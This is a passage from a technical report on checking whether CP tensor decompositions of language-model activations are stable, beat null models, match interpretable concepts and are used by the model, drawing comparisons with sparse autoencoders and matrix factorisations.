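Core consistency measures how well the data suit CP's rule that vectors from different components never combine. The researcher keeps the fitted vectors, puts them into a Tucker decomposition, and solves for the core tensor G by least squares. If CP describes the data well, G is close to the tensor I, which has ones where p, q and s are equal and zeros elsewhere:

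core consistency = 100 × (1 − Σ_p Σ_q Σ_s (G[p,q,s] − I[p,q,s])² / R)

Core consistency is normally 100 for a perfect fit and has no lower limit. *The core consistency of a compressed tensor* (2018) describes the usual procedure, which is to fit a range of ranks and choose the largest rank R at which core consistency is still reasonably high.

Core consistency can show that a fit has failed even when its error is small. The tensor W has no best two-component fit, and its two-component approximations have a core consistency of about −300 however small their error becomes.

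A high value is weaker evidence. *Automatic Unsupervised Tensor Mining with Quality Assessment* (2015) notes that a single component always scores 100, so the merged component that made the two prompts of the small tensor look nearly alike does too. The two components fitted after the positions of prompt 2 were swapped also score 100, because they fit the table exactly, even though their directions are wrong. The same paper points out that the common expectation of values above 50 comes from chemical data, some of which have perfect CP structure.

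The measure also stops working at high ranks. If R exceeds the number of positions T, the position vectors can't all be linearly independent, so least squares can't separate their contributions. Even an exact fit then scores only 100 × T/R, assuming the vectors in the other two modes are independent. With 64 positions, an exact fit with 1,000 components would score 6.4. For PARAFAC2, *Probabilistic PARAFAC2* (2018) repeats advice to examine the residuals and factor vectors as well, which seems sensible for CP too.

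### Comparing two sets of components

CP returns its components in no particular order, so comparing two fits starts with pairing them up. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. If all vectors have length one, the match score of a pair is

score = (1 − |λ − λ′| / max(λ, λ′)) · |a · a′| · |b · b′| · |c · c′|

The first term compares the weights, and the other three are the cosines between the factor vectors. The factor match score of the two fits is the average over all pairs.

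If two matched components have equal weights and cosines of 0.95 between their prompt vectors, 0.90 between their position vectors and 0.80 between their hidden-dimension vectors, their score is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.68. The average cosine is 0.88, which looks much better even though the hidden-dimension vectors point 37 degrees apart in activation space. If the weights were 10 and 8, the score would fall to 0.55. *All-at-once Optimization for Coupled Matrix and Tensor Factorizations* (2011) set a far stricter standard for recovering known components from artificial data, equivalent to a score of 0.97 for three modes (0.99 for each factor matrix, multiplied together).

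The modes differ in how much agreement arises by chance. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.012, while two random vectors with entries drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 have a cosine of about 0.75. Prompt and position vectors with mostly positive entries can agree well by chance, so it is better to report the three cosines separately. It is also useful to report a score for each component, because an average of 0.95 could mean that 19 of 20 components came back exactly and one did not come back at all.

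### Different starts

The simplest way to use the factor match score is to fit the same data from, say, 20 random starts and compare the resulting components. *Unsupervised EHR-based Phenotyping via Matrix and Tensor Decompositions* (2022), a study of patient records, recommends interpreting the best run, for example the one with the lowest error. The software can be checked in a similar way. The CP program in *muxvizpy* (2026), a Python library for biological networks, found the same components as an established program when both were run on an artificial tensor with known structure.

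Agreement between restarts shows that the result doesn't depend on the starting point, but only if the restarts begin from different points. Some programs can compute the starting point from the data, and then every run gives the same answer. All restarts also use the same data, so a component that fits a chance pattern in those data can come back every time.

The latents an SAE learns can depend heavily on its random initialisation. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random initial weights. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both matched it to the same latent in the other SAE, with cosine similarities of at least 0.7. In SAEs with 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B, only 30% of latents were shared. In smaller SAEs for Pythia-160M, 42% were shared,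 and with nine runs about 35% of a run's latents still had no counterpart in any other run. The overlap increased with longer training and decreased with larger dictionaries.

Shared latents were easier to describe on average, but many unshared latents also had clear descriptions. One responded to abbreviated place names and institutions in legal citations. An unstable latent is therefore not necessarily meaningless.

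Later work offers a partial explanation. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable latents contribute little to reconstruction and lie in small subspaces that do come back. The runs would then differ mainly in which axes they find within those subspaces. The same would happen with CP components that share a vector, such as the pair that described the days of the week. Researchers should therefore also compare the subspaces that groups of components span.

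CP may do better than SAEs on this test, because SAEs in practice have no guarantee comparable to Kruskal's condition. But two CP runs that stop at different fitted tensors can still produce different components.

### Different data and different ranks

Fitting the decomposition separately to two halves of the prompts tests whether the components depend on particular texts. The halves share no prompts, so only the position and hidden-dimension vectors can be compared. Leaving out the weights, the component in the example would score 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72.

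A component that appears in both random halves of a dataset is unlikely to be a fit to noise in a few prompts. But the halves share the dataset's quirks, such as reused prompt templates, so taking the two halves from different sources is a stricter test. A real feature can also be missing from one half if it is rare. If it occurs in only two prompts, a random split puts both in the same half about 50% of the time.

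Ghosh and colleagues varied the amount of data instead, training SAEs on 5 to 500 million activations. In one set of SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, 2% of latents closely matched the 500-million version after training on 5 million activations, and 29% did after 50 million. Reconstruction was nearly as good at the smaller sizes, so a researcher who stops collecting text when the error levels off may stop long before the components stabilize. The 29% is hard to judge by itself, because Paulo and Belrose's results suggest that two runs on 500 million activations would not agree completely either.

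Changing R slightly is another test, since it can alter every component. A component that appears at every R from 18 to 22 depends less on the arbitrary choice of R than one that appears only at 20.

A component that splits as R increases can seem to have disappeared. In the earlier example, (1, 0, 1) splits into (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and each part has a cosine similarity of only 0.71 with the original. So it makes sense to add such parts together before comparing them with the original.

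### Null tensors

Simple properties of the data, such as correlated hidden dimensions, can produce components that pass all these tests. A null tensor keeps some of those properties and randomises the rest. The researcher applies the whole procedure to the real tensor and to, say, 99 null tensors, then calculates

p = (1 + number of null tensors that score at least as high as the real one) / (1 + number of null tensors)

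The score can be the agreement between halves or the accuracy on held-out blocks. If no null tensor reaches the real score, p is 0.01. Testing 20 independent components separately at p < 0.05 would produce at least one false positive 64% of the time. Comparing each real component with the highest-scoring component of each null tensor avoids this.

| Null tensor | What it keeps | What it destroys |
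|---|---|---|
| Positions shuffled separately in each prompt | Every activation, and which prompt it came from | The alignment of positions between prompts |
| Prompts shuffled separately at each position | Every activation, and its position | The link between tokens of the same prompt |
| Prompts shuffled separately for each hidden dimension | Each hidden dimension's profiles along the text | The directions in activation space |
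| Random numbers with matching covariance | Averages and correlations along each mode | More complex structure, such as rare features |
| Activations from a randomly initialised model | The text, its tokens and their positions | Everything the model learned in training |

Each slice has to be shuffled differently. Using the same new prompt order in every slice changes nothing, because CP doesn't depend on the order of the entries along a mode.

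Shuffling the positions is probably the most informative of these tests for CP. It moves whole activations within their prompts, so principal component analysis, which treats the activations as a plain list, gives the same directions before and after. If CP fits the shuffled tensor equally well, the position mode contributes nothing, and CP's directions deserve no more trust than those from a matrix factorisation. The researcher should subtract each position's average activation first, because components that capture only position could otherwise account for the whole difference in fit.

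*Unexpected events trigger task-independent signaling in VIP and excitatory neurons*, a study of mouse visual cortex, used a shuffle that keeps known groups intact. The mice saw a series of images with some unexpectedly missing. The researchers shuffled the trials separately for each neuron, but only among trials of the same type. This preserved each neuron's response to an image or an omission, but destroyed the information about which neurons varied together. Shuffling the same way within jailbreak prompts and within benign prompts would show whether CP components contain more than the average difference between the two groups.

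### Matching the covariance

*Structure in neural population recordings*, a paper in *Nature Neuroscience*, raised the possibility that apparent structure in a population of neurons is a by-product of simpler features of the data. To test this for activations, a researcher can generate a random tensor with the same averages and correlations:

Y[i,t,k] = M[i,t,k] + Σ_i′ Σ_t′ Σ_k′ P[i,i′] · Q[t,t′] · S[k,k′] · Z[i′,t′,k′]

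M contains the averages and Z contains independent draws from a normal distribution. P, Q and S are square roots of the covariance matrices for prompts, positions and hidden dimensions, scaled so that Y has the right total variance. CP will find components in Y too, but they reflect only these averages and correlations.

Whether a component beats noise depends on which properties of the activations the null tensor preserves. *How (not) to assess the importance of correlations* (2013) discusses two sets of random data used for comparison with neural recordings. One kept only each neuron's firing rate, and the other, stricter set also kept how often a given number of neurons were active together. The paper criticises the researchers who used the stricter set for never showing directly that it matched their recordings. For activations, normally distributed numbers can reproduce the high variance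 of a few hidden dimensions but not their rare extreme values. A component that captures those values could therefore beat this null tensor without representing anything of interest.

### Random models and random directions

Running the same text through an untrained model tests whether the components come from anything the model has learned. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) did this for SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. A separate language model described 100 latents from each SAE, then tried to identify which tokens activated each latent from its description.

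In many cases, the scores for random models were close to those for trained ones, although the gap was wider for the smallest models. Scores were near chance only in a control where each token received a new random vector every time it appeared. An ordinary random model gives the same token the same starting vector each time, and many of its latents responded to a single word, such as "papers" or "tasks". In the trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens. This difference showed up in a measure of how many different tokens activate a latent, but not in the average scores.

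CP components could reflect individual tokens in the same way. A random model's hidden dimensions don't correspond to the trained model's, so component directions can't be compared between the two, but prompt vectors can. If a component's prompt vector also appears in the random model, the text alone can explain how the component's strength varies across prompts.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2026 follow-up by Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, left the model unchanged and fixed either the SAE's decoder directions or its encoder at random values. In a milder version, the decoder directions could change during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting values. These SAEs scored close to fully trained ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), on finding known concepts with a few latents (0.69 against 0.72) and on targeted edits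 to the model (0.73 against 0.72).

The milder version is less random than it sounds. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting value can still reach a cosine of 0.6 with a target at right angles to that starting value, which is high in a space with 2,304 dimensions. Its success therefore shows that standard scores differ little between rough and fully trained directions, but not that directions are irrelevant.

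The same control would be easy to run for CP. A researcher could set the hidden-dimension vectors to random values, fit only the prompt and position vectors, and train the jailbreak classifier on the result. If this classifier still did well, the original classifier's accuracy would not be evidence for the directions CP found.

### Planted components

A test can also fail because the method is too weak to find what is there. To measure this, a researcher can add a known component to the real activations:

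X′[i,t,k] = X[i,t,k] + s · ‖X‖ · a[i] · b[t] · c[k]

Here ‖X‖ is the size of the tensor, the three vectors have length one, and s is the relative size of the planted component. The procedure is as follows:

1. Choose a, b and c, and add the component at several values of s, including 0.
2. Fit CP to each new tensor and record the highest match score between the planted component and any fitted one, leaving out the weights.
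3. Repeat with other vectors and plot the average score against s.

The score at s = 0 measures how much agreement arises by chance. The curve should rise from there towards 1, and the point where it passes, say, 0.9 can be used as a practical detection limit. The rare feature described earlier, which appears on one token in 100,000, has a relative size of about 0.002. If recovery starts only at s = 0.05, not finding such a feature among the components is no evidence that the model lacks it.

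Random planted vectors make the task too easy, since they barely overlap with anything in the data. Battaglino and colleagues note that components are harder to recover when their factor vectors are similar, and that with noise, the best fit is not exactly the best match to the true components. Planting a direction with a cosine of 0.5 to an existing strong component would be more realistic. A second curve could show how recovery changes when the planted profile moves by a few tokens from prompt to prompt. Even then, good recovery only shows that CP can find such a component, not that the model contains any.

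For SAEs, the closest equivalent is a test on entirely artificial data. Korznikov and colleagues generated 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time. When all directions were equally common, one type of SAE recovered 99.9% of them, while another recovered three directions despite explaining about 67% of the variance. When some directions were much more common than others, as is likely in real text, all four types of SAE tested explained about 71% of the variance, but the best recovered 43% of the directions and the other three recovered 7 to 9%, almost all of them among the most common.

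### The precedent from neuroscience

Neuroscientists call CP tensor component analysis, a name Williams and colleagues gave it in 2018 when they applied it to tensors of neurons × time steps × trials. They first tested it on simulated networks, including one whose true signals and their strengths in each trial were known, and an artificial network recorded while it learned a simple decision task. They then analysed recordings from mice and monkeys. In the mice, the method extracted gradual changes in activity during learning, according to *WormTensor*, a later paper on worm brains.

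The first simulation had the structure that CP assumes, so its success shows that the method works when that assumption holds. In *Transforming Behavioral Neuroscience Discovery with In-Context Learning and AI-Enhanced Tensor Methods*, Goulart, Ahn and colleagues (2026) also object that the 2018 work did not identify a reliable way to choose the number of components. Even so, the method has become established. In *The geometry of cognition*, Bayones, Narain and Rossi-Pool (2026) list it among the methods that recover trial-to-trial differences that averaging would hide.

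A similar first step for language models would be to fit CP to small transformers trained on known processes, like those of Shai and colleagues, because the researcher would already know which planes the decomposition should find.

Trials are easier to align than prompts because an experimenter can tie each trial to an event. *Single-Trial Representations of Decision-Related Variables by Decomposed Frontal Corticostriatal Ensemble Activity* aligned every trial to the moment of the animal's choice and measured activity in 200-millisecond windows, so a given time step falls at roughly the same stage of the decision in every trial. *The structure is the message* (Tan and Meyer, 2024), an introduction to tensor methods for biologists, gives the general rule that measurements can share a mode only if each of its labels means the same thing for all of them. "Sample 1" from the liver and "Sample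 1" from the skin don't belong together if the numbers are arbitrary, and the same is true of "Position 12" in two unrelated prompts.

Researchers could copy the experimenters by choosing an event in the text, such as the first verb or the end of a question, and counting positions from there. Tokens near the event would have comparable roles, but the alignment would get worse with distance.

Good alignment doesn't guarantee that CP is the best description. On the recordings from monkey motor cortex, Pellegrino and colleagues' model of the network that produced the activity predicted the hidden blocks better than CP did at low ranks.

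### Components that are stable for uninteresting reasons

Suppose half the prompts have 40 tokens, the other half have 64, and the researcher pads the short ones to 64. If the padding tokens all have nearly the same activation, they form an almost perfect CP component. Its prompt vector is high for short prompts, its position vector is high from position 41 onwards, and its direction is the activation of a padding token. This component would come back from every start and in both halves of a data split, and it would help predict hidden blocks. It would also do better than components fitted to a tensor with shuffled positions, because shuffling scatters the padding. If jailbreaks tended to be longer than benign prompts, it could also help classify them.

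Comparing it with the random model would show that this component is an artifact, since padding tokens also resemble one another in that model. Cutting all prompts to the same length would remove it.

Song and Zhong found a smooth position curve even with random tokens, which suggests that position alone can have the same effect. Subtracting the average activation at each position removes most of this, but not a position effect whose strength varies between prompts.

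Token frequency is harder to remove. A component might be strong in prompts that have many commas or contain code. A researcher can predict the entries of each prompt vector from the prompt's length and its counts of common tokens, then test the predictions on separate prompts. If the predictions are accurate, the component may only measure how often certain words appear. But they would also be accurate for a component that represents French text, because French text contains French words. To tell the two apart, the researcher needs prompts with similar words but different meanings.

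## Do the components stand for concepts, and does the model use them?

Nobody seems to have answered either question for CP components of language model activations. A component can appear in every fit and beat every null tensor, yet match no concept people would recognise, or match one the model never uses. Most available tests come from work on SAEs, and some need adapting for CP.

### A label has to fit every mode

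A good label fits all three of a component's factor vectors. Suppose a component is strong in jailbreak prompts that give the model a persona. The label "role-play" fits its prompt vector. If its position vector peaks at positions 3 to 8, the label also has to explain that peak, which might occur because the persona's name usually appears there. The component's direction should also relate to role-play, and a researcher can check this by looking at which output words the direction makes more likely.

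Language models usually write the labels for SAE latents. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes three stages. One model writes a description from the texts that activate a latent most strongly, a second model uses the description to make predictions, and the researcher combines the scores of many latents. In simulation scoring, which OpenAI researchers introduced in 2023, the second model predicts the activation at every token. In detection scoring, it only predicts which texts activate the latent. Detection scoring and the use of open models together made scoring about 150 times cheaper. In fuzzing, some tokens are marked and the second model judges whether they fit the description.

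AnTenA, a demonstration system from June 2026, applies the idea to tensor components. Ahn, Der and Papalexakis (2026), in *AnTenA*, fit CP or a neural extension of it, then give a language model the entries with the highest values in each mode. In a table of publications, these entries can be authors, conferences and keywords. The model describes what they have in common and then takes two tests:

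- In the forward test, it picks entries that belong to the component but are missing from the list it saw. The candidates come from the top 50 entries of all the components.
- In the backward test, it looks for a false entry that the system has taken from a very different component and added to the list.

Ahn and colleagues demonstrate this on film and publication data but report no scores for either test. With ten true entries and one false entry, a random guess would be right 9% of the time in the backward test. A model could also pass by spotting the odd one out without using the label. Passing this way would show that the true entries belong together, but not that the label is right.

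Activations are harder to label than publications because hidden dimensions have no names. A researcher would have to replace the list of top hidden dimensions with something readable, such as the output words that the component's direction promotes. AnTenA can also require all values to be non-negative, so that a high value always means strong membership. Activations can be positive or negative, but flipping the signs of two factor vectors at a time can often make the prompt and position vectors mostly positive.

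### How labels get undeserved scores

Token-by-token scoring would be misleading for CP. A component's position profile has the same shape in every prompt, so predicting b_r[t] at each position can score well without using the label. If the prompt strengths have mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, and the position values have mean 1 and standard deviation 1, these predictions have a correlation of 0.82 with the true strengths.

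SAE evaluations contain a similar shortcut. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined fuzzing tests for 500 latents on Neuronpedia, a public website of SAE latents. The website's software had cut most examples to put the strongest activation on the middle token. Answering "yes" whenever the middle token was marked gave a balanced accuracy of 97.9%, compared with 83.8% for the language models that used the descriptions. Chen reconstructed the marks from the website's code because they had not been stored, but a rule that only counted the marks scored 96.9%.

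Chen then cut ordinary text at random points, which removed the position cue. One scorer's predictions correlated with the true activations at 0.33 when it had the right descriptions and at 0.01 when the descriptions were shuffled among the latents. The best rule based on position alone also scored about 0.01. These comparisons are better evidence that a scorer is using the descriptions than a high score alone.

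For CP, the fairest version of the test is probably to predict the component's strength in each prompt, as a single number, using prompts that the labelling model was not given. These prompts should cover the whole range of strengths, whereas the AI judge for crosscoders was given only the strongest activations.

Even with these precautions, a single score can be unreliable. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored the same SAE latents repeatedly, using different random samples of text. Stable differences between latents explained almost none of the variation in simulation scores and only 7 to 18% of the variation in detection scores. The ten highest-scoring latents in one sample overlapped with the ten highest-scoring in another about as much as chance would predict, or less. A researcher who scores 20 CP components only once therefore can't trust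 the resulting ranking.

A label can also be accurate but too general. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) analysed 722 SAE latents that experts had labelled by hand. There were only 235 different labels, and 82.1% of the latents shared a label with at least one other. The label "plural nouns" applied to 101 latents. Detection scoring can't reveal this, because it never compares one latent with another. McCann proposes a discrimination score, which measures how well a latent's label picks out the texts that activate it but not a similar latent. If two CP components were both labelled "role-play", this score would be about 0.5, the same as guessing.

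### Finding a component's strength in a new prompt

Testing a label on unseen prompts requires the component's strength in each of them. The researcher can find it with the same regression as in the prompt step of alternating least squares. If x[t] is the new prompt's activation at position t, and s_r is the unknown strength of component r with its weight λ_r included, then

g_r = Σ_t b_r[t] · (x[t] · c_r)

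Σ_q V[r,q] · s_q = g_r, where V[r,q] = (b_r · b_q) × (c_r · c_q)

The number g_r measures how well the prompt matches component r, and V corrects for overlaps between components.

In the small example from the beginning of the report, component 1 has position vector (1, 2) and direction (1, 0, 1), and component 2 has (0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). Suppose a new prompt contains component 1 at strength 2 and nothing else. Its activations are (2, 0, 2) and (4, 0, 4). This gives g₁ = 20 and g₂ = 4, and the equations are

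10 s₁ + 2 s₂ = 20

2 s₁ + 2 s₂ = 4

The correct solution is s₁ = 2 and s₂ = 0. If we ignore the overlap and divide each g by the component's own entry in V, we get 20/10 = 2 and 4/2 = 2, so component 2 seems as strong as component 1 even though it is absent.

The projection that Kadali and Papalexakis used to score new prompts for jailbreaks is even simpler, because it leaves out the position vectors. For the activation (4, 0, 4), the dot products with the two directions are 8 and 4, so component 2 wrongly appears half as strong as component 1, because the directions are not at right angles. This mixing hardly affects detection, since a linear classifier can compensate for it, but it matters when a researcher wants to label or remove a component.

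We can also use least squares to test the position profile. If the directions are linearly independent, we can solve for the strengths at each position separately, using only the directions. In the example, component 1 then has strengths 2 and 4, which are proportional to its position vector (1, 2). If the strengths in unseen prompts followed a different pattern, the direction might still be meaningful, but the position vector would describe only the prompts used for fitting.

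The regression becomes unreliable when components are similar. *On Accelerating the Regularized Alternating Least Square Algorithm for Tensors* (2015) notes that the required inverse may not exist when factor vectors are collinear, and uses a pseudo-inverse instead. If two components have identical position and hidden-dimension vectors, the pseudo-inverse splits their shared strength equally between them, but the equal split is only a convention. If their outer products b_r ⊗ c_r have a cosine of 0.99, the inverse exists, but the noise in the estimated strengths is about seven times as large as it would be if the outer products were orthogonal.

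### Removing a component

To test whether the model uses component r, a researcher can subtract its contribution while the model is running:

x[i,t] → x[i,t] − λ_r · a_r[i] · b_r[t] · c_r

The later layers then run on the changed activations. In the small example, component 2 has strength 3 in prompt 1. Removing it changes the activation at position 2 from (2, 3, 5) to (2, 0, 2) and leaves position 1 unchanged. Removing a component is far more selective than skipping a whole layer, as in the jailbreak experiment.

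A common alternative removes everything along a direction. For component 2, this would change (2, 3, 5) to (2, −1, 1), because it also removes the part of component 1 that lies along (0, 1, 1). It would also change position 1, where component 2 is absent. The CP edit avoids both problems, but only if the estimated strengths are right.

Zero is not always a neutral value. If a component has a strength of about 10 in every prompt, removing it produces activations that the model never encounters, and the output may get worse for that reason alone. A gentler edit gives prompt i the strength from another prompt j:

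x[i,t] → x[i,t] + λ_r · (a_r[j] − a_r[i]) · b_r[t] · c_r

A component's label should predict the effect of changing its strength. If a component represents formal tone, replacing its strength in a casual prompt with its strength in a formal one should make the continuation more formal without changing its topic. The edit applies only to positions the tensor covers, because b_r has no entries for words the model writes later.

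Several controls are needed to interpret a change in the output:

| Control | What stays the same | What an equally large effect would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Random direction | Size of the edit at every position | Any disturbance of this size has the effect |
| PCA direction | Size of the edit at every position | A matrix method would have been enough |
| Most similar SAE latent | Size of the edit at every position | An SAE already contains a direction that works as well |
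| Shuffled position vector | Direction and total size | The position profile doesn't matter |
| Unrelated text | The whole procedure | The edit damages the model in general |

The random direction is the easiest control to beat. In a 4,096-dimensional space, it barely overlaps with the directions along which activations vary, so the later layers may hardly respond to it. A PCA direction is a harder test because activations vary along it. To test the component on unrelated text, the researcher can estimate its strength in each prompt, remove the component, and measure how much the model's predictions change. A component for role-play should be nearly absent from a recipe, so removing it should barely change the predictions.

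### Edits that work for the wrong reason

An edit can have the expected effect without matching anything the model normally does. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this happens with activation patching, which copies part of an activation from one prompt into another. Their toy network, as Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) describe it in *Whose Effect Is It?*, stores a number x as the activation x · (1, 0, 1) and computes its output as the dot product with (0, 2, 1). The output is therefore x and comes entirely from the third entry. The first entry changes with x but has no effect on the output. The second entry would affect the output, but it is always zero.

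Now suppose x is 0 in one prompt and 1 in the other, and we copy only the part along (1, 1, 0)/√2 from the second prompt to the first. The activation changes from (0, 0, 0) to (0.5, 0.5, 0), and the output changes from 0 to 1, as it would if we had copied the whole activation. But the third entry, which the network uses, is still 0. The copied direction combines a difference that has no effect with an entry that the network never uses.

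Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in a real language model that was predicting which of two names comes next in a sentence. Copying one direction within a feed-forward layer reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%, while copying all of that layer's neuron activations slightly increased it. They argue that directions in the activations passed between layers are less prone to this problem. Other researchers dispute whether this is an illusion, since such effects could also reveal hidden causal structure.

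CP is partly protected from this fault because least squares builds each hidden-dimension vector as a weighted sum of the activations, so an entry that is zero in every activation is also zero in every component. In the toy network, CP would find the direction (1, 0, 1). However, an entry that is inactive in the two prompts under study may be active elsewhere in the tensor. If CP merges that activity with an unrelated pattern, the resulting direction can have the same fault.

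Tanyel and Ayvaz provide a way to measure the problem by comparing the effect of copying one direction with the effect of copying the whole activation at the same place. If we split an activation into parts at right angles, their effects add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest moves the output in the opposite direction.

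They found many such cases with distributed alignment search, a method that trains a direction so that copying it changes the model's answer. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, copying one trained direction in the last activation before the output had three times the effect of copying the whole activation. At the word "very" in another sentence, copying the whole activation at layer 12 had no measurable effect, but copying only the trained direction moved the output about half as far as changing the entire input. When they trained directions to match a target effect instead of maximising the effect, most of the excess disappeared.

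CP doesn't use the model's output during fitting, so it is less likely to find exaggerated effects. They can still appear if a researcher tests hundreds of components and reports the one that changes the output most. Comparing a component with the whole activation is also unusually simple for CP. A component covers every position at one layer, and copying that layer's activations from another prompt at every position gives exactly the other prompt's output, provided both prompts have the same length. The effect of swapping a component's strength can then be expressed as a fraction of this total effect. Since CP components are usually not at right angles, their separate effects may not add up to the total.

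Passing all these controls still wouldn't show that CP is the right description. In the Othello experiments, edits based on products of squares and colours worked, but so did edits along plain directions.

### What matrix methods have achieved

Other unsupervised methods have already passed tests of this kind without a third mode. In *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features via Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025) arrange the neuron activations of one feed-forward layer as a neurons × tokens matrix A and approximate it as

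A ≈ ZY, with every entry of Y at least zero

Each column of Z is a feature that involves a small share of the neurons, and Y gives the strength of each feature at each token. A feature's entries can be positive or negative, but its strength can't be negative. The researchers fitted 100 to 400 features per layer in GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B.

GPT-4o-mini described each feature from the texts where that feature was strongest, then wrote five sentences that expressed the concept and five neutral ones. More than 75% of the features matched the concept sentences better than the neutral ones. This is a fairly easy test, because unrelated features would pass about half the time. The scores were comparable to those of published SAEs and better than those of SAEs trained on the same small dataset.

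In the steering test, Shafran and colleagues amplified a feature while the model continued the words "I think that". They tried seven strengths and both signs, and GPT-4o-mini rated the resulting text for fluency and for how well it expressed the intended concept. The factorisation beat the SAEs at every layer tested in Llama and Gemma. It often matched or beat difference-in-means, which uses labelled sentences to find the direction from neutral text to text about a concept. For later layers, though, each feature's description came from the words that the feature promotes in the output, so some of the match between text and description was guaranteed. This applied to all the methods, so it affects the absolute scores more than the comparison.

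A more specific experiment used the days of the week in GPT-2 Large. Amplifying the neurons that all seven day features shared raised the scores of all seven day names by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying the neurons that belonged to only one day raised that day's score by 0.5 to 4.5 and lowered nearly all the other days' scores. The effects of CP components would need to be this precise. The study was small, though, with fewer than 500 features per layer, and it did not systematically compare random starts.

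The second method represents activations as points in many overlapping regions. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, use a mixture of factor analysers, which approximates an activation in region k as

x ≈ μ_k + W_k z

where μ_k is the centre of the region, the columns of W_k are ten directions of variation within it, and z gives the position along them. They trained mixtures with 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions on 100 million activations from each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. One region collected uses of the word "National", and its directions separated sports leagues from government committees. The directions within a region can rotate freely, so only the space they span is meaningful, as with CP components that share a vector.

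To test whether the model uses the components, Shafran and colleagues ran a benchmark in which a method must isolate one variable, such as a city's continent, and change the model's answer by editing only that variable. The table gives accuracies in percent. Its last two columns are masking and distributed alignment search. Both use labelled examples, but masking uses them only to choose which hidden dimensions to edit.

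| Model and variable | PCA | SAE | Mixture | Masking | Alignment search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 69.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma, language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma, country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma, multiple choice | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 92.0 |
| Llama, continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| Llama, language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 63.1 | 69.1 |
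| Llama, country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
| Llama, multiple choice | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 |

The mixture was the best of the three unsupervised methods in seven of the eight rows, although choosing which of its parts to edit still required labels. It also learned its regions from the benchmark's training prompts, which may have helped. PCA beat the SAEs in four rows, so it is a serious baseline for CP.

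In steering tests, the mixture's centres had a median score about twice that of SAE latents on Gemma and about a third higher on Llama, except at layer 8. The researchers also estimated that a person could interpret 96% of the mixture's decomposition and 29% of the SAEs'. These figures are hard to compare because a mixture splits an activation into only two parts, while an SAE splits it into many latents, and the tests of interpretability differed. Graduate students judged the mixture's second part by whether similar activations shared a concept. For SAEs, an AI judge checked whether each latent's existing description fitted the text.

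CP's third mode has to add something that these methods lack. A mixture with 1,000 regions contains 11,000 vectors, so any difference between it and 20 CP components would mostly reflect size. A fairer test would fit CP, PCA and semi-nonnegative factorisation to the same activations with the same number of components. The researcher could then make the same edit in three ways: with a CP direction and its position profile, with that direction and a flat profile, and with a matrix method's direction at whatever strength it has on each token. If the third edit works as well as the first, the position mode has added nothing to the edit.

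### The search for belief geometry in Gemma

The most complete example of these tests on a pretrained model is *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, April 2026). Levinson looked for places where Gemma-2-9B represents several possibilities at once. A belief about which of three hidden states produced a text consists of three probabilities that add up to 1. It can be drawn as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state.

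Levinson first tested the method where the answer was known. A small transformer learned sequences from five independent hidden processes, much like the models that Shai and colleagues studied. Levinson trained SAEs on its activations, grouped latents with related directions, and fitted a triangle or similar shape to each group. With the best settings, five groups each matched a different process. The recovery was partial, with the share of variance explained (R²) ranging from 0.31 to 0.89 and averaging 0.61. These figures are probably somewhat optimistic because Levinson used the known answers to help identify the best settings.

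Levinson then applied the same method to 16,384 SAE latents from layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. Thirteen groups of 4 to 26 latents had a suitable shape with three or four corners. When Levinson divided the latents into groups at random, only three groups passed the same screening. No one knows which beliefs Gemma tracks in ordinary text, so the remaining tests could not check the results against a correct answer.

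The predictive test compared how well a group's position in its triangle and the best single latent in the group predicted the probabilities of 50 next tokens. If the latents merely cover different parts of the triangle, one of them may predict as well as the position does. Position predicted better than the best latent in five groups, either near the corners or in the interior, and in none of the random groups. According to one table caption, a random group passed in the interior, but the results in the table include no such group.

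In the semantic test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the corners in 20 separate rounds, and another language model tried to match unseen text to the labels. A group went on to the causal test if at least two corners scored 0.15 or more. This threshold is lenient, because guessing among three labels would score 0.33, but five of the 13 groups still failed to meet it.

The causal test pushed Gemma's activations from one corner towards another and checked whether the new text matched the target label. The eight remaining groups scored between 0.12 and 0.42, and the random groups between 0.15 and 0.36. Steering alone therefore barely distinguished the real candidates from the random ones. These are the five groups that passed the predictive test:

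| Group | Suggested meaning | Near corners | Interior | Steering score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512_181 | Content, function or specialised words | Passed | Passed | Did not qualify |
| 512_229 | Complexity of the syntax | Passed | Passed | Did not qualify |
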